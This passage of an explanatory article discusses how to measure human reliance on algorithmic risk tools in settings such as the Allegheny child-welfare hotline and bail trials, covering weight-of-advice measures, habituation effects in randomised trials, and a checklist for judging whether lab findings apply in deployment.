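Correcting for both label errors and decisions worked well when the error rates were known, and less well when they had to be estimated. When errors were equally common in both directions, correcting only for decisions worked slightly better.

In further tests, the method did badly when an anchor was wrong. The researchers ran these tests on data from a health insurance lottery in Oregon and a job-training programme, to which they added label errors. One anchor assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome, but the highest estimated risk in the Oregon data was about 85%. Estimates using that anchor were poor, while estimates using the known overall rate and a group with no risk were good. In a real deployment, nobody would have the true outcomes needed to discover this mistake.

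### What measures without labels can say

Agreement and switching rates avoid all these estimates. For numerical answers, researchers can use the *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) singles out among common reliance measures as the one that extends to such tasks:

**Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)**

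If a worker first puts a child's risk at 30%, sees a score equivalent to 70%, and settles on 40%, the weight of advice is 0.25. The measure is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. The switching rate also leaves out such cases, so if workers and a tool agree on 95% of cases, both measures describe only the other 5%.

Measures that don't use outcome labels are good for detecting whether a tool influences staff. In the early Allegheny data, the share of reports that staff screened out fell sharply at a score of 18, where the "mandatory screen-in" label began. The risk of placement presumably differs little between families just below and just above that cut-off, so most of the drop is probably due to the "mandatory screen-in" label. Randomly varying the score, as in the admissions trial, gives stronger evidence. An agency can also check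 whether staff treat the same score differently for Black and white families, or follow the tool more often after managers complain about overrides.

These measures can't show whether the influence was good. Guo and colleagues point out that if the person and the AI are both uninformative, any amount of reliance gives about the same result. Raees and Papangelis note that someone who accepts all of an accurate tool's advice may do well just by complying, without telling good advice from bad.

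So a report based on these measures should say that workers moved towards the score in 30% of disagreements, not that they under-relied on it. Even that figure can miss changes in what people notice, as the measure of agreement did in Colorado.

### Trials when people get used to a tool

Trials have another problem, which is that people's behaviour changes as they use a tool. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They recommend measuring four effects. Suppose that after several months, different groups of workers get these shares of decisions right:

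| Group | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 60% |
| Using it for the first time | 70% |
| Have used it all along | 65% |
| Used it all along, but have just lost it | 55% |

The *immediate effect* is +10 points (70 − 60) and the *habituation effect* is −5 (65 − 70). They add up to the *global effect* of +5. The *skilling effect* is −5 (55 − 60), which suggests that workers have become worse at deciding alone. A trial that reported only the global effect would make the tool look mildly useful without showing that its benefit had halved.

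Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four. Some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest either start using it or lose it at staggered times.

The bail and Colorado trials instead randomised cases, so the same judge or team worked both with and without the score. This design can give biased estimates when experience with the tool changes how people use it. Suppose the tool is right 80% of the time, half of the cases show its advice, and constant use would eventually make people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, a long trial would then understate the global effect by 6 percentage points, because people who see the advice only half the time don't get fully used to it. The researchers in the bail trial found no evidence that earlier cases affected the judge's later decisions, but they acknowledged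 that their test may have been too weak.

When a trial scores people's decisions against a poor proxy, habituation to the tool can look like improvement. For example, a tool might match the proxy 80% of the time but the true outcome only 45% of the time. If people become 20 points more likely to agree with the tool as they practice, whether its advice is right or wrong, their accuracy rises by 12 points when measured against the proxy but falls by 2 points when measured against the true outcome.

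The double wedge design needs many decision-makers. In simulations of growing deference to the tool, it needed at least 175 to estimate the global effect with less total error than randomising cases, even with strong habituation. With weak habituation, it needed more than 3,600. A county hotline has far fewer. Wang and Baiocchi also assume that colleagues don't influence one another, which is doubtful in an office where screeners and supervisors sit together. They suggest randomising whole sites where colleagues do influence one another, but this requires many sites.

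*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a general guide to AI trials, warns against "narrow proxies that are easy to score" and asks researchers to state which people, tasks, organisations and AI systems a finding is meant to apply to. It also sets a strict threshold of p < 0.005 for new causal claims. The fall in Colorado's harm index had a p-value just under 0.05, so it would not meet that threshold. An agency that can run only a small trial may gain more from a more trustworthy outcome than from a more elaborate design.

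### Deciding whether a lab result applies

In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues suggest comparing the lab task with the real one on whether decisions affect outcomes and which biases are likely. Evidence from experiments and workplaces suggests also comparing people's aims, their experience and the feedback they get. The table applies this comparison to the finding that highlighting influential words reduced under-reliance on advice about hotel reviews.

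| What to compare | Hotel-review experiment | Allegheny hotline |
|---|---|---|
| **Target:** does the tool predict what people care about? | Yes, whether a review is fake | Only partly, since it predicts foster placement |
| **Information:** do people know things that the tool doesn't? | Little, as both have the text | Yes, including what the caller said |
| **Effect of decisions:** can a decision change or hide the outcome? | No | Yes |
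| **Aims:** does anything besides accuracy count? | Probably not | Yes, including the burden on families |
| **Users:** who are they, and how long do they use the tool? | Online recruits judging 16 reviews | Trained staff, over months or years |
| **Feedback:** what do people learn afterwards? | The right answer, for two practice reviews | Perhaps placements, but rarely whether a child was safe |

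The procedure is then:

1. Separate what people did from whether it was right. In the experiment, people who saw highlighted words switched to correct advice more often. Calling this a fall in under-reliance requires a good label.
2. If the target differs, or decisions affect the outcome, don't carry over the verdict on reliance. At most, expect the change in behaviour to carry over.
3. If information, aims, users or feedback differ, ask whether the difference could remove or reverse the change in behaviour, as it might for a worker who already accepts the forecast.
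4. If it could, test the change on a small scale in the deployment. The hotline could show explanations to a random half of its workers, see whether their decisions change, and ask a panel to review a sample from both groups without knowing which is which.

If the two settings match on all six points, the lab result is a reasonable first guess for the deployment. The hotel-review study differs from the hotline on the first point and on most of the others, so the hotline should treat the study's result only as an idea to test.
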